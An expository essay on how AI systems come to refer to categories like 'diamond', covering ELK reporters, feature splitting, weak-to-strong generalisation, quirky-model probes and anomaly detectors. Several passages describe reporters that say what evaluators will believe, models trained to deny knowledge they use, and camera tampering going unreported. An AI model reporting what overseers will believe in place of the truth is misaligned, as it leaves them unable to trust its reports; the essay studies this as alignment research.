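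The obvious remedy, which can't be applied in full, is to count a label as correct only if the speaker would keep it *whatever* else she truthfully learned. This excludes the label the jeweller gave using his probe, since the magnifier would change his mind. But nobody can show a person everything, and she wouldn't understand an atom-by-atom description of the vault. Somebody has to select and summarise the facts, and the catoblepas experiment shows that merely changing the order of two statements can change the answers. Testing the word might also change its meaning. After a long enough briefing on jadeite, a carver might agree to call it jade, and his agreement wouldn't show whether he had learned something about his word or adopted a new use for it.

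A verbal explanation such as "This stone is silicon carbide" helps the labeller only if the reporter has translated "silicon carbide" correctly. Devitt and Porter make the corresponding point about theories on which a word refers to whatever fits a description. Such a theory explains one word by means of others, so some words must have a more direct link to the world. Developers can shorten this chain of words by showing people the doubled edges as well as describing them. For a category that has no human name, showing may be the only option.

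Field's rule suggests a more cautious way to build the reporter. Developers who can't decide between several translations of "diamond" could keep them all, and let the reporter answer "yes" or "no" only when every translation gives the same answer. Suppose they keep "mined diamond", "diamond of any origin" and "diamond or moissanite". The reporter will answer "yes" for a mined diamond, "no" for a cubic zirconia, and "unclear" for a laboratory-grown diamond or a moissanite. If the model is right about the stone, the reporter is honest, and the right translation is on the list, every "yes" and every "no" is correct, because the right translation must have given the same answer.

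With a longer list of translations, the reporter answers fewer questions, but no less accurately. If the developers add "any of the four kinds", the reporter can no longer answer "no" for a cubic zirconia, but it still won't answer "yes", and the owner will know to look more closely. The guarantee fails if the right translation is missing from the list. A world model that has never separated diamond from moissanite has no category that means diamond alone, so the developers couldn't put one on the list.

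## Whether a richer world model makes the right kind easier to pick out

If a model has a single category for all clear, brilliant crystals, developers can't use it to translate "diamond" correctly, so the model needs at least enough detail to separate diamond from its look-alikes. Detail beyond that may not help, because a more detailed model also has more categories that the word might refer to.

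### What the extra detail provides

Suppose the vault's world model represents both what each stone is made of and the people who look at the stones. It then separates the four materials in the stone record, although the speakers often confused them. It can also predict the results of tests that nobody ran. The record includes only a glance and a thermal probe, but the model could predict what a magnifier would have shown in each of the 20 moissanites and what the speaker would have said next.

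Several proposed solutions to the disjunction problem depend on predicting what people would say in hypothetical situations. Fodor's conditions depend on what people would call cubic zirconia if diamonds no longer caused them to say "diamond", which a set of labeled examples doesn't show. The withdrawal test depends on what a speaker would say if she learned more. A detailed world model could estimate both, and developers could read the answers without translating the model's internal representations, because a microphone can record what people say. But developers would still have to set up the hypothetical situation inside the model. To swap a diamond for a moissanite, for example, they would first have to find where the model represents each.

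Grouping diamonds together also helps a detailed model make predictions, even without labels. If the model identifies a stone as a carbon lattice, it can predict the stone's hardness, its density, how it bends light and how fast it conducts heat. Knowing only that the stone is "diamond or moissanite" allows fewer predictions, since its facet edges may or may not look double. Knowing only that it is one of the four kinds gives almost no information about how fast it conducts heat. The lattice category should therefore be more useful than the list of lookalikes to a system trained to predict well. Researchers could test this in a network that had never seen a label by altering whatever part of its activity responds to diamonds and checking whether all these predictions changed together.

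### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis made a related proposal in the 1980s, in reply to Putnam. Putnam had argued that if a set of sentences is consistent and the world contains enough objects, there is always a way of assigning referents to the words that makes every sentence true. If reference only had to make people's sentences true, "diamond" could refer to almost anything.

Lewis answered that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, whereas things that share an unnatural one may have only a made-up description in common. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. He took the fundamental properties of physics to be perfectly natural, and ranked other properties roughly by how long a definition they need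 in those terms. Diamond has a fairly short definition. "Diamond or moissanite" needs two definitions joined by "or", and "looks like diamond to a shopper" needs an account of the shopper's eyes and brain.

This does well on the stone record. If only single kinds may compete, "diamond" mispredicts 520 of the 4,220 labels that people gave at a glance, "moissanite" 680, "cubic zirconia" 900 and "glass" 3,520. So "diamond" scores best on the same labels that made cubic zirconia the most common cause. Selling more cubic zirconias doesn't change the result, because people call them "diamond" less than half the time. Each additional hundred adds 40 errors for "diamond" and 60 for "cubic zirconia". But people call every moissanite "diamond", so with more than 180 moissanites in the record, "moissanite" would have fewer errors than "diamond". Naturalness can't prevent this, for the same reason that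 Rupert's restriction to natural kinds couldn't.

Applying Lewis's idea to a machine is also difficult because the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. We find this complicated, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Lewis avoided the problem by requiring definitions in terms of fundamental physics, but a network's shortest definitions use whatever categories it has learned, which may differ from those of physics.

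### Whether different learners find the same categories

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth expects most of these categories to be familiar. He favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which different learners that model the same world tend to arrive at the same categories. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the categories of a powerful AI system. If it fails badly, a faithful translation might be too long for the system to hold.

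Wentworth thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, basically rejects the hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter, and gives him about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right. The disagreement looks narrower in a reply below the post, evidently by Yudkowsky. The writer would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but expects larger differences in categories that concern what the system can do with things. The writer expects the largest differences in categories whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

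By this standard, "diamond" should be one of the easier words to translate, since being a carbon lattice doesn't depend on who is looking. "Looks like diamond" depends on the observer, and so perhaps does "real diamond" as some buyers use it. Many other words are hard to classify. One participant in the discussion lists "marriage" as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker, but another objects that a Catholic priest may say a couple whose marriage the Church has annulled were never married, while their neighbours say they were. Even if every AI system had a category for diamond, we couldn't conclude much about "harm" or "consent".

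Researchers have tested a version of the convergence claim by comparing networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they represent the same data in increasingly similar ways, even when one handles images and another text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the method of measurement produced part of the apparent similarity. Wider networks score as more similar by chance, and so do deeper ones, which have more pairs of layers from which researchers usually report the best match.

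Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in a test that gave 1,024 images to 17 vision models and the images' captions to 12 language models, making 204 pairs of models. They repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a second measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They also measured agreement about near neighbours by taking the ten items that each model places closest to a given item and counting how many the two models have in common. The correlation between this measure and capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

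*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison had mixed up the question of how far apart the items are with the question of whether the models have to agree on distances or only on which items go together. Using the same 204 pairs of models, the paper joined all 1,024 items within each model into the shortest possible tree, then counted how many of the tree's 1,023 links two models shared. Every pair shared more links than chance would produce, so the agreement isn't confined to near neighbours. It mostly disappeared when the models also had to agree on distances. Under a rule that cuts a link's credit to about 37 percent if the two distances differ by 1 percent, the neighbour score kept 5.8 percent of its original value and the tree score 5.5 percent. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, as the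 paper points out, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened.

These results are less encouraging for the disjunction problem than they first appear. Landau and Keren's objection still applies, since two models score well if both place a moissanite among diamonds. Separating the two stones presumably depends on how much distance a model puts between them, and the models agree much less about distances. All 12 language models also learned from human writing, and some of the vision models from human labels or captions, so the models may have picked up some of their shared categories from us, including our mistakes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

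A better test would use laboratory-identified stones, many of them good simulants, and networks trained on data from different instruments without human labels. If the networks agreed more closely on the boundary between diamond and moissanite as they became more capable, Wentworth would be right about diamond. If the boundary moved whenever the instruments changed, there would be no shared category for the word "diamond" to refer to.

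### When the model has too many candidates, or none

The four kinds in the stone record can form 15 categories, counting every combination. If a better model divides diamond into mined, laboratory-grown, coated and polycrystalline stones (masses of tiny crystals grown together), it has seven kinds and 127 possible categories. With 20 kinds, there would be more than a million.

Some of the new candidates are plausible meanings of "diamond". A toolmaker would call a polycrystalline lump diamond, even though it is unsuitable for jewelry. The chemical definition on Arbital also covers lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon found in some meteorites. Its atoms have the same four bonds as diamond's, but its layers stack differently. Mineralogists don't count lonsdaleite as diamond, but most people have never had a reason to decide. Arbital compares such cases to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person.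 Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide whether chimpanzees qualify, and may still not know how to decide even after learning everything about their brains.

Finer categories also make it harder to say what counts as a disjunction. In the seven-kind model, diamond is a disjunction of four kinds, and "diamond or moissanite" only adds a fifth. A rule against disjunctions would exclude both, unless the model has a category for the lattice that the first four share.

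A richer world model may not contain the right kind at all. According to Arbital, a realistic system is likely to describe things at several levels, using wings when it thinks about flight and atoms when it thinks about chemistry, and to change its most efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without considering what any individual believes. Similarly, a system with a rich model of the jewellery market might forecast it very well from prices and fashions without representing what any stone is made of, and so have no category for diamond.

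Even when the category exists, its translation may be longer in a richer world model. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the world model. If the machine's model describes the world as fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to objects. The model of the person stays the same size, so past some point the penalty favours the simulator. They add that this particular example couldn't continue for ever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

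### Features that split and features with holes

Researchers can see categories multiply in sparse autoencoders. These tools learn a list of features, called a dictionary, and represent each pattern of a network's activity as a sum of a few of them. They are trained to reproduce the activity accurately and to use few features at a time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first aim is directly tied to what the network does.

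Larger dictionaries tend to split features. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), the dictionary has separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad feature with several narrower ones that hardly overlap and together cover about the same cases. A small dictionary might therefore have a feature for diamond, and a larger one only features for rough, yellow and ring-set diamonds. The network could still have the general category, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the missing general feature may be the one that matters to the network's behaviour.

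Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases, because a narrower feature responds to them instead. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that comes to mean "female name except for Lily" once another feature specialises in Lily. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a proof by Chanin and colleagues of why training encourages this. To apply the proof to diamonds, let a network's activity be *w*₁ for a colourless diamond, *w*₁ + *w*₂ for a yellow one and zero for anything else, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are perpendicular directions. One dictionary has a feature for diamond, *w*₁, and a feature for yellow, *w*₂, and a yellow diamond activates both. Another has *w*₁ for colourless diamonds and a single feature, *w*₁ + *w*₂, for yellow ones. Both reproduce the activity perfectly. But if 20 of the 200 diamonds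 are yellow, the first dictionary uses 220 activations and the second only 200, so training favours the second. Developers who matched "diamond" to *w*₁ in the second dictionary would get a reporter that classified yellow diamonds as something other than diamonds.

The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger dictionaries and in those that use fewer features at a time. These rates are high, but the researchers measured them against categories they had chosen and labelled themselves, not against the network's own units, so a dictionary may describe the network correctly and still disagree with their list. The tool also seems to cause part of the problem. *C²R* (2026) proposes an additional training penalty for spreading one feature over several entries, and presents it as reducing both splitting and absorption. If changing the tool can do that,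 at least some of the missing categories were present in the network.

No size of autoencoder dictionary is obviously right. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that a single feature can often be approximated as a mixture of a few simpler ones. Intervening on the network would be more informative than reading the dictionary. If changing one direction in the network's activity altered its predictions about the hardness and heat conduction of every variety of diamond, but not those about moissanite, the network would have a single category for diamond, however many features the autoencoder listed. If researchers needed a different direction for each variety, and needed more of them in larger networks, added detail would have split the category.

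### Why fit to the labels does not decide

Diamond fits the labels speakers gave at a glance better than any other single kind, but a network isn't limited to single kinds. "Diamond or moissanite" fits slightly better, and "looks like diamond to this speaker" fits perfectly because it reproduces each speaker's mistakes.

A detailed world model could contain that last category, despite its apparent complexity. The model in the vault has to predict what people will do when they see a stone, so it needs to represent how stones look to them. One participant in the discussion under Wentworth's post expects AI systems that predict human affairs to represent human values, because those values help to predict what people do. Representing human mistakes is useful for the same reason. "What people take for diamond" may be as convenient a category for the model as the carbon lattice.

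We can measure a category by the length of the message needed to send the 4,220 labels to a colleague who already has the stones. The message would contain a definition of "diamond" and a list of the exceptions. The table shows roughly how many bits, or yes-or-no digits, the list would need.

| Definition | Labels mispredicted | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diamond | 520 | 2,270 |
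| Diamond or moissanite | 500 | 2,210 |
| Diamond, or taken for diamond by this speaker | 10 | 100 |
| Looks like diamond to this speaker | 0 | 0 |

"Diamond" takes fewer bits overall than "diamond or moissanite" if adding "or moissanite" to the definition takes more than about 60 bits. It takes fewer than "looks like diamond to this speaker" only if describing the speaker's eyesight and habits takes at least about 2,270 bits more than "diamond" needs. Anyone who had to start from physics, as Lewis did, would need far more, but a model that already represents the speaker might need only a few bits to refer to her.

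Collecting more labels of the same quality makes this worse. With ten times as many labels, listing the exceptions to "diamond" would take about 22,700 bits, but the definitions would stay the same length. However strongly a developer prefers simple categories, enough repetitions of the same mistakes will outweigh that preference. Better labels do help. If the labellers use a thermal probe, "diamond" has only 20 exceptions, which take about 180 bits to list, and if they also used a magnifier, it would have none. "Looks like diamond to this speaker" would then fit no better than "diamond", and simplicity could decide between them. Training experiments are needed to find out which category a real network learns.

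### The reporter that accepts either answer

Accurate labels don't remove every disjunction. Christiano and colleagues assumed error-free labels and asked whether limits on computation would favour a direct translator over a human simulator. This seemed likely, because a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the images, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

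They then considered also counting the predictor's computation as part of the reporter's, up to the point where the reporter has the information it needs. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, which later tears. A translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will tear in view of the camera, because what people will believe depends on that.

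A third reporter can be quicker than the translator. It answers "yes" once it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. Since either is enough, it will sometimes finish when the translator would have to continue. In training, what people believe about the diamond is true, so this reporter makes no more mistakes than the translator.

It fails when a competent thief first tampers with the camera and means to go ahead only if nobody will ever find out. At that point the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will take the diamond, but it has already computed that nobody will believe he did, so the reporter stops and reports that the diamond is there. The same could happen with a simulant. If the predictor computes that the next stone on the pedestal will convince everyone before it computes whether the stone is carbon or silicon carbide, nothing makes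 the reporter wait for the second result.

This is Fodor's "S or T" problem again, but here the disjunction has the advantage because it takes less time to establish, not because it correlates better with the symbol. A richer world model increases that advantage, because when each further step of prediction takes a lot of computation, it is worth searching for even a small chance to stop early.

Christiano and colleagues thought that limits on computation might still favor the translator enough if the training questions were chosen cleverly, and they left this for further research. The either-or reporter benefits only if its shortcut sometimes saves computation during training. Researchers could test this on small predictors with variables they designed themselves, by penalizing computation and seeing which reporter training produces as the predictors grow.

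### Counting the exceptions as errors

A category in a real network will probably never match diamond exactly. Developers could still decide that it means diamond and treat the mismatches as the network's mistakes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard examine when this is reasonable.

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction. A simple program is a causal abstraction of a network if groups of the network's variables correspond to the program's variables, and changing a group has the same effect as changing the variable it corresponds to. In their main example, a network takes two pairs of pictures as input and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose the network works like this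 program, except that one pair of different pictures puts it in the state that normally means "same". We would naturally say that the network has misrepresented that pair. But a second program with the exception built in would match the network perfectly, and under that program the network makes no mistake. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to be possible only if we may prefer some abstractions to others that fit better.

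They suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler program. The larger system may treat the odd result as an error and tend to correct it, and simpler programs may predict better what the network will do next. To test both reasons on an example, suppose that some state of a network occurs for 199 of 200 diamonds, 3 of 20 moissanites and nothing else. The category "diamond" then has four exceptions, and "diamond or moissanite" has 18. A category that fits perfectly has to list particular stones, so it doesn't help predict the next one. Treating the four exceptions as errors seems right. But if the state occurs for 19 of the 20 moissanites, "diamond" has 20 exceptions and "diamond or moissanite" has only two, so the same reasoning selects the disjunction. The method identifies which simple category the network has, but that may not be the category people mean.

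The method also needs limits on how developers may match a network's variables with a program's. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without such limits, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. Roughly, the proof requires only that the network be large enough and that its layers not lose information. With a contrived enough matching, developers could therefore find either "diamond" or "diamond or moissanite" in the same network. In practice, Sutter and colleagues struggled to find these matchings even though they knew they existed. Most researchers allow only linear matchings, such as rotations of the space of a layer's activity. A rotation was enough to reveal the obvious program in a network trained on the pairs of pictures. But some small networks store information in ways that no linear matching captures.

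Geiger and colleagues don't think any fixed limit will suit every system. They put more weight on whether a matching still predicts the network's behaviour in cases that weren't used to find it. In one study they cite, Huang and colleagues (2025) located the variables that a language model used to judge whether a price lay between two numbers. Those variables helped predict whether the model would still be right when the price was in Turkish lira. Developers could likewise find a network's diamond state using colourless stones, then try yellow diamonds and a simulant that was new to the network. If the state also occurred for the new simulant, the earlier exceptions were probably not slips, and "looks like diamond" would be the better description.

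Researchers could also test whether the network corrects itself. If its diamond state has wrongly activated for three moissanites, they can show it the stones' doubled facet edges and see whether the state switches off. That correction would be similar to the buyer's when the jeweller tells her about her stone.

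## What models learn from systematically mistaken labels

A network trained on the labels people gave to stones at a glance might learn to recognise diamonds, or diamonds and moissanites, or whatever those people take for diamonds. Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. A labeller who calls every moissanite a diamond makes a systematic error, unlike one who ticks the wrong box at random one time in ten. If the training data contains no lookalikes, every label can be correct without settling whether "diamond" means diamonds or anything that looks like one.

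Real labels usually contain both random and systematic errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies methods from survey research to separate the two. It distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous items, by an annotator's steady tendencies, and by an annotator's inconsistency over time.

### Random errors

Suppose the labellers could identify every stone in the record but wrote down the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. They would label 180 of the 200 diamonds "diamond", along with 100 cubic zirconias, 300 pieces of glass and two moissanites. Glass would then be the most common cause of the label, but a network that could tell the materials apart and gave each its most frequent label would label only diamonds "diamond".

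*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that keep training themselves while in use, cites a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that label errors leave the best solution unchanged, even at substantial rates, if they don't depend on the input. But if the errors fall mostly on cases the model already gets wrong, further training reinforces its mistakes. Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore have quite different effects.

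*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of systematic and random label errors. The researchers recorded the internal activity of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family as it processed science questions. A simple classifier, the supervisor, learned the task from only some of the features in that activity, then labelled 13,000 more questions. A second classifier, the student, trained on those labels with access to all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student became hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were correct. When the researchers instead trained it on equally inaccurate labels, made by flipping correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

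They also added random flips to a supervisor's own labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A network trained on the stone record could likewise ignore the labellers' random mistakes and still learn to classify moissanites as diamonds.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

These comparisons were part of a larger project at OpenAI. People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do, and Burns and colleagues used a weak model to stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model did better than its supervisor. To measure it, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling, and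 calculated

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that merely copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size |
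| Predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, although training rewarded them only for agreeing with the supervisors' labels. This is probably because a large pretrained model already has some grasp of the task, and the labels mainly indicate which task people want done. For "diamond", the labels would only have to identify a category that the network already had.

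The students still copied some of the errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. They point out that a student with unlimited data, trained only to match the labels, should copy its supervisor perfectly.

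One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers even when they differed from the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The remedy would help with moissanite if the network's first guess already separated it from diamond, but would reinforce the mistake if that guess grouped them together.

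Later work has mostly clarified why the method works and what limits it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reran the experiment on 12 pairs of open models and 15 language tasks. To explain how a student that gets 60 percent right can reach 75 percent by learning from a supervisor that gets 70 percent right, it examines the knowledge each model has that the other lacks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training for too long. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a statistical model of the problem, that even brief training on biased labels does not give a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the truth as the data grow.

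Human labels for word meanings cause similar trouble. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Standard supervised systems had scored between 79 and 83 percent for a decade. The researchers had a frontier language model relabel the usual training corpus, then retrained three of these systems and changed nothing else. Scores rose by several points on test sets whose labels had not changed. The old training labels had therefore limited the systems' performance, though the gain doesn't show how many of the labelling errors followed a pattern.

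### Mistakes in marked contexts

A student in these experiments gets no signal about which labels are wrong, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) supplied one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training answer is correct when the name "Alice" appears in a question and follows a mistaken rule when "Bob" appears. For addition, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. For capitals, it picks the largest city in the region.

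The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at one layer, on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference between following Bob's rule and giving the correct answer. When the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method still recovered 75 percent. For two subjects, capitals and book authorship, Bob's mistaken rule was hard for the models to learn, which made the scores unreliable. For the other subjects reported, the best method recovered between 40 percent (science questions) and 92 percent (whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere).

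These models therefore kept track of the correct answer while giving a wrong one. Similarly, a model could call a moissanite "diamond", as it was trained to do, and still represent it as a different material. But the researchers needed Alice's correct labels to train probes that found the correct answer. When they applied probes trained on Bob's labels to Alice's questions, the probes did not match the model's output, which suggests that they had learned Bob's rule itself. A probe trained on jewellers' labels from 1997 might likewise learn "diamond or moissanite".

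Developers could create marked contexts of their own by recording how each labeller examined the stone. Labels given after a glance would correspond to Bob's, and labels given after an examination with a thermal probe and a magnifier would correspond to Alice's. This would help with any simulant that at least some labellers can detect.

Newer methods look for hidden knowledge in other ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026), which combines sparse autoencoders with interventions on the network, claims to identify the knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the most effective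 way to extract the fact was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. The researchers had chosen the secret, so they knew the correct answer.

### Detecting the switch

Developers could try to detect when a model has changed the way it works, as ARC proposed, instead of extracting the right answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector to the models' activity on Alice's easy questions, and tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random question of Bob's as more unusual than a random question of Alice's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detectors averaged 0.95.

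That test was probably too easy, since a detector could succeed by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each of the two names with a set of 16 and used different names for fitting and testing. This made detection harder on most tasks. They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For every kind of arithmetic, the best detector scored above 0.97 on both models. On the other subjects, Llama's scores were much lower, and many were close to chance.

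Some of the scores were low because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on three of those subjects, so there was little to detect. But Llama had learned to do so when judging whether a review was positive, and the best detector on that task reached only 0.74. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the technique isn't ready for high-stakes use.

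The detectors also did about equally well whether or not the mistaken rule gave the correct answer. The best average score for Llama was 0.79, with 0.81 on questions where the rule gave the correct answer and 0.77 where it did not. A high score from a detector therefore indicates that the model is using Bob's method or responding to one of Bob's names, not that its answer is wrong. With the stones, such a detector might flag a moissanite, but it might equally flag a diamond that a labeller had examined in an unfamiliar way.

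### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues ask what feedback can achieve in principle. Their June 2026 formalisation uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose variables include an agent's decisions and rewards. In a diagram of the vault, the stone's material affects the camera's images, which in turn affect both the system's answer and the evaluator's verdict. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from the material to the reward, because the evaluator can't observe the material.

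An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable, so an honest answer can be untruthful. A football referee will sometimes be honest but wrong because he lacks information, for example when the linesmen he relies on have misled him. Another referee may disregard an accurate report because he has a bad model of the situation and wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes.

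Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent's observations settle the question and the agent performs close to optimally under every change in its environment. Their proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that such an agent must have learned an almost exact causal model of its surroundings. When both conditions hold, feedback that rewards true answers also rewards honest ones. Correct feedback can encourage honesty even in an agent with poor information, since its best guess is also the answer most likely to earn the reward.

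Mistaken feedback has this effect only if the mistakes are noise. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The stone record is an example for a network whose only information about each stone is its material.

| Kind of stone | Called "diamond" at a glance | Most likely label | Is that label correct? |
|---|---:|---|---|
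| Diamond | 95% | "Diamond" | Yes |
| Cubic zirconia | 40% | Not "diamond" | Yes |
| Glass | 3% | Not "diamond" | Yes |
| Moissanite | 100% | "Diamond" | No |

People mislabeled cubic zirconia 400 times and moissanite 20 times, but this network can learn only the mistakes about moissanite. It would earn the most reward by calling both diamonds and moissanites "diamond".

A more perceptive network could learn more of the mistakes. Suppose the 400 cubic zirconias that fooled people were all among the 500 smallest. A network that took size into account would predict that people call one of those 500 stones "diamond" 80 percent of the time, and would score best by using the same label. The finding that larger students copied fewer errors need not contradict this, because the theorem describes agents that already perform optimally by the training objective, and the students had limited training.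 Burns and colleagues add that their students had never learned to imitate small models, while future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

### Properties that never come apart

Correcting every label removes the learnable mistakes from training, but "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe" then earn the same reward there. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, a training method with no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may produce an agent that follows either rule. They don't show how likely each outcome is, and their result doesn't cover methods that examine a network's internal workings. Ordinary training may still happen to favour one rule, but researchers would have to test that experimentally.

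In the quirky models, the correct answer in Alice's contexts is also the answer the model is about to give, so a linear probe trained there could learn to track either. Mallen and colleagues tested these probes in Bob's contexts, where the two can differ. Probes on the middle layers generally still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. They therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. Two methods that learn mainly from the consistency of a model's answers, without labels for individual questions, rarely tracked the output on any layer, but they were less accurate overall.

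Image classifiers also show that a network can rely on a property people would ignore. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and the texture of its fur occur together. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with altered images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two animals, people's matched the shape about 96 percent of the time and a standard network's about 22 percent. After training on images with scrambled textures, the same type of network relied mostly on shape.

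Langosco and colleagues report a similar result from a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels made this less common.

A few cases that separate the properties can therefore make a large difference. For "diamond", these would be correctly labelled simulants, which developers can supply only if they already know about them. A network trained before anyone had made moissanite would have had no such examples to separate "diamond" from "diamond or moissanite". These experiments suggest that the category it learned would depend on the type of network, its earlier training and even the layer that developers read.

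### How far the results carry over

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers and used them to score the results, and often to develop the methods. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. Johnston and colleagues needed to know the mistaken rule to set aside models that had failed to learn it. Developers with an undetected simulant in their data could not check their methods or models in these ways.

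The models also shared the researchers' concepts. GPT-4's training text very probably included questions much like the science questions in the tests, so the correct answers were already familiar. The quirky models' training data included correct labels under Alice's name. Diamond would now be a poor test for a language model, because its training text will include many statements that moissanite is not diamond.

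One experiment partly avoids this problem. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time. A simple classifier trained on one network's internal activity was right 60.7 percent of the time with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent with correct ones. For the other network, the figures were 64.2 and 74.9 percent. Training on AlexNet's labels closed 58 and 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy reached with correct labels, on categories that nobody had taught the two networks. But people had chosen those categories because they could see the differences between them.

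Training on a weaker model's mistaken labels can also make the correct answer easier to read from a network's internal activity. On some of the language tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels were right 72 percent of the time on the original model, and 78 percent after the model had trained on the weaker model's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. The researchers still needed correct labels to train the probes.

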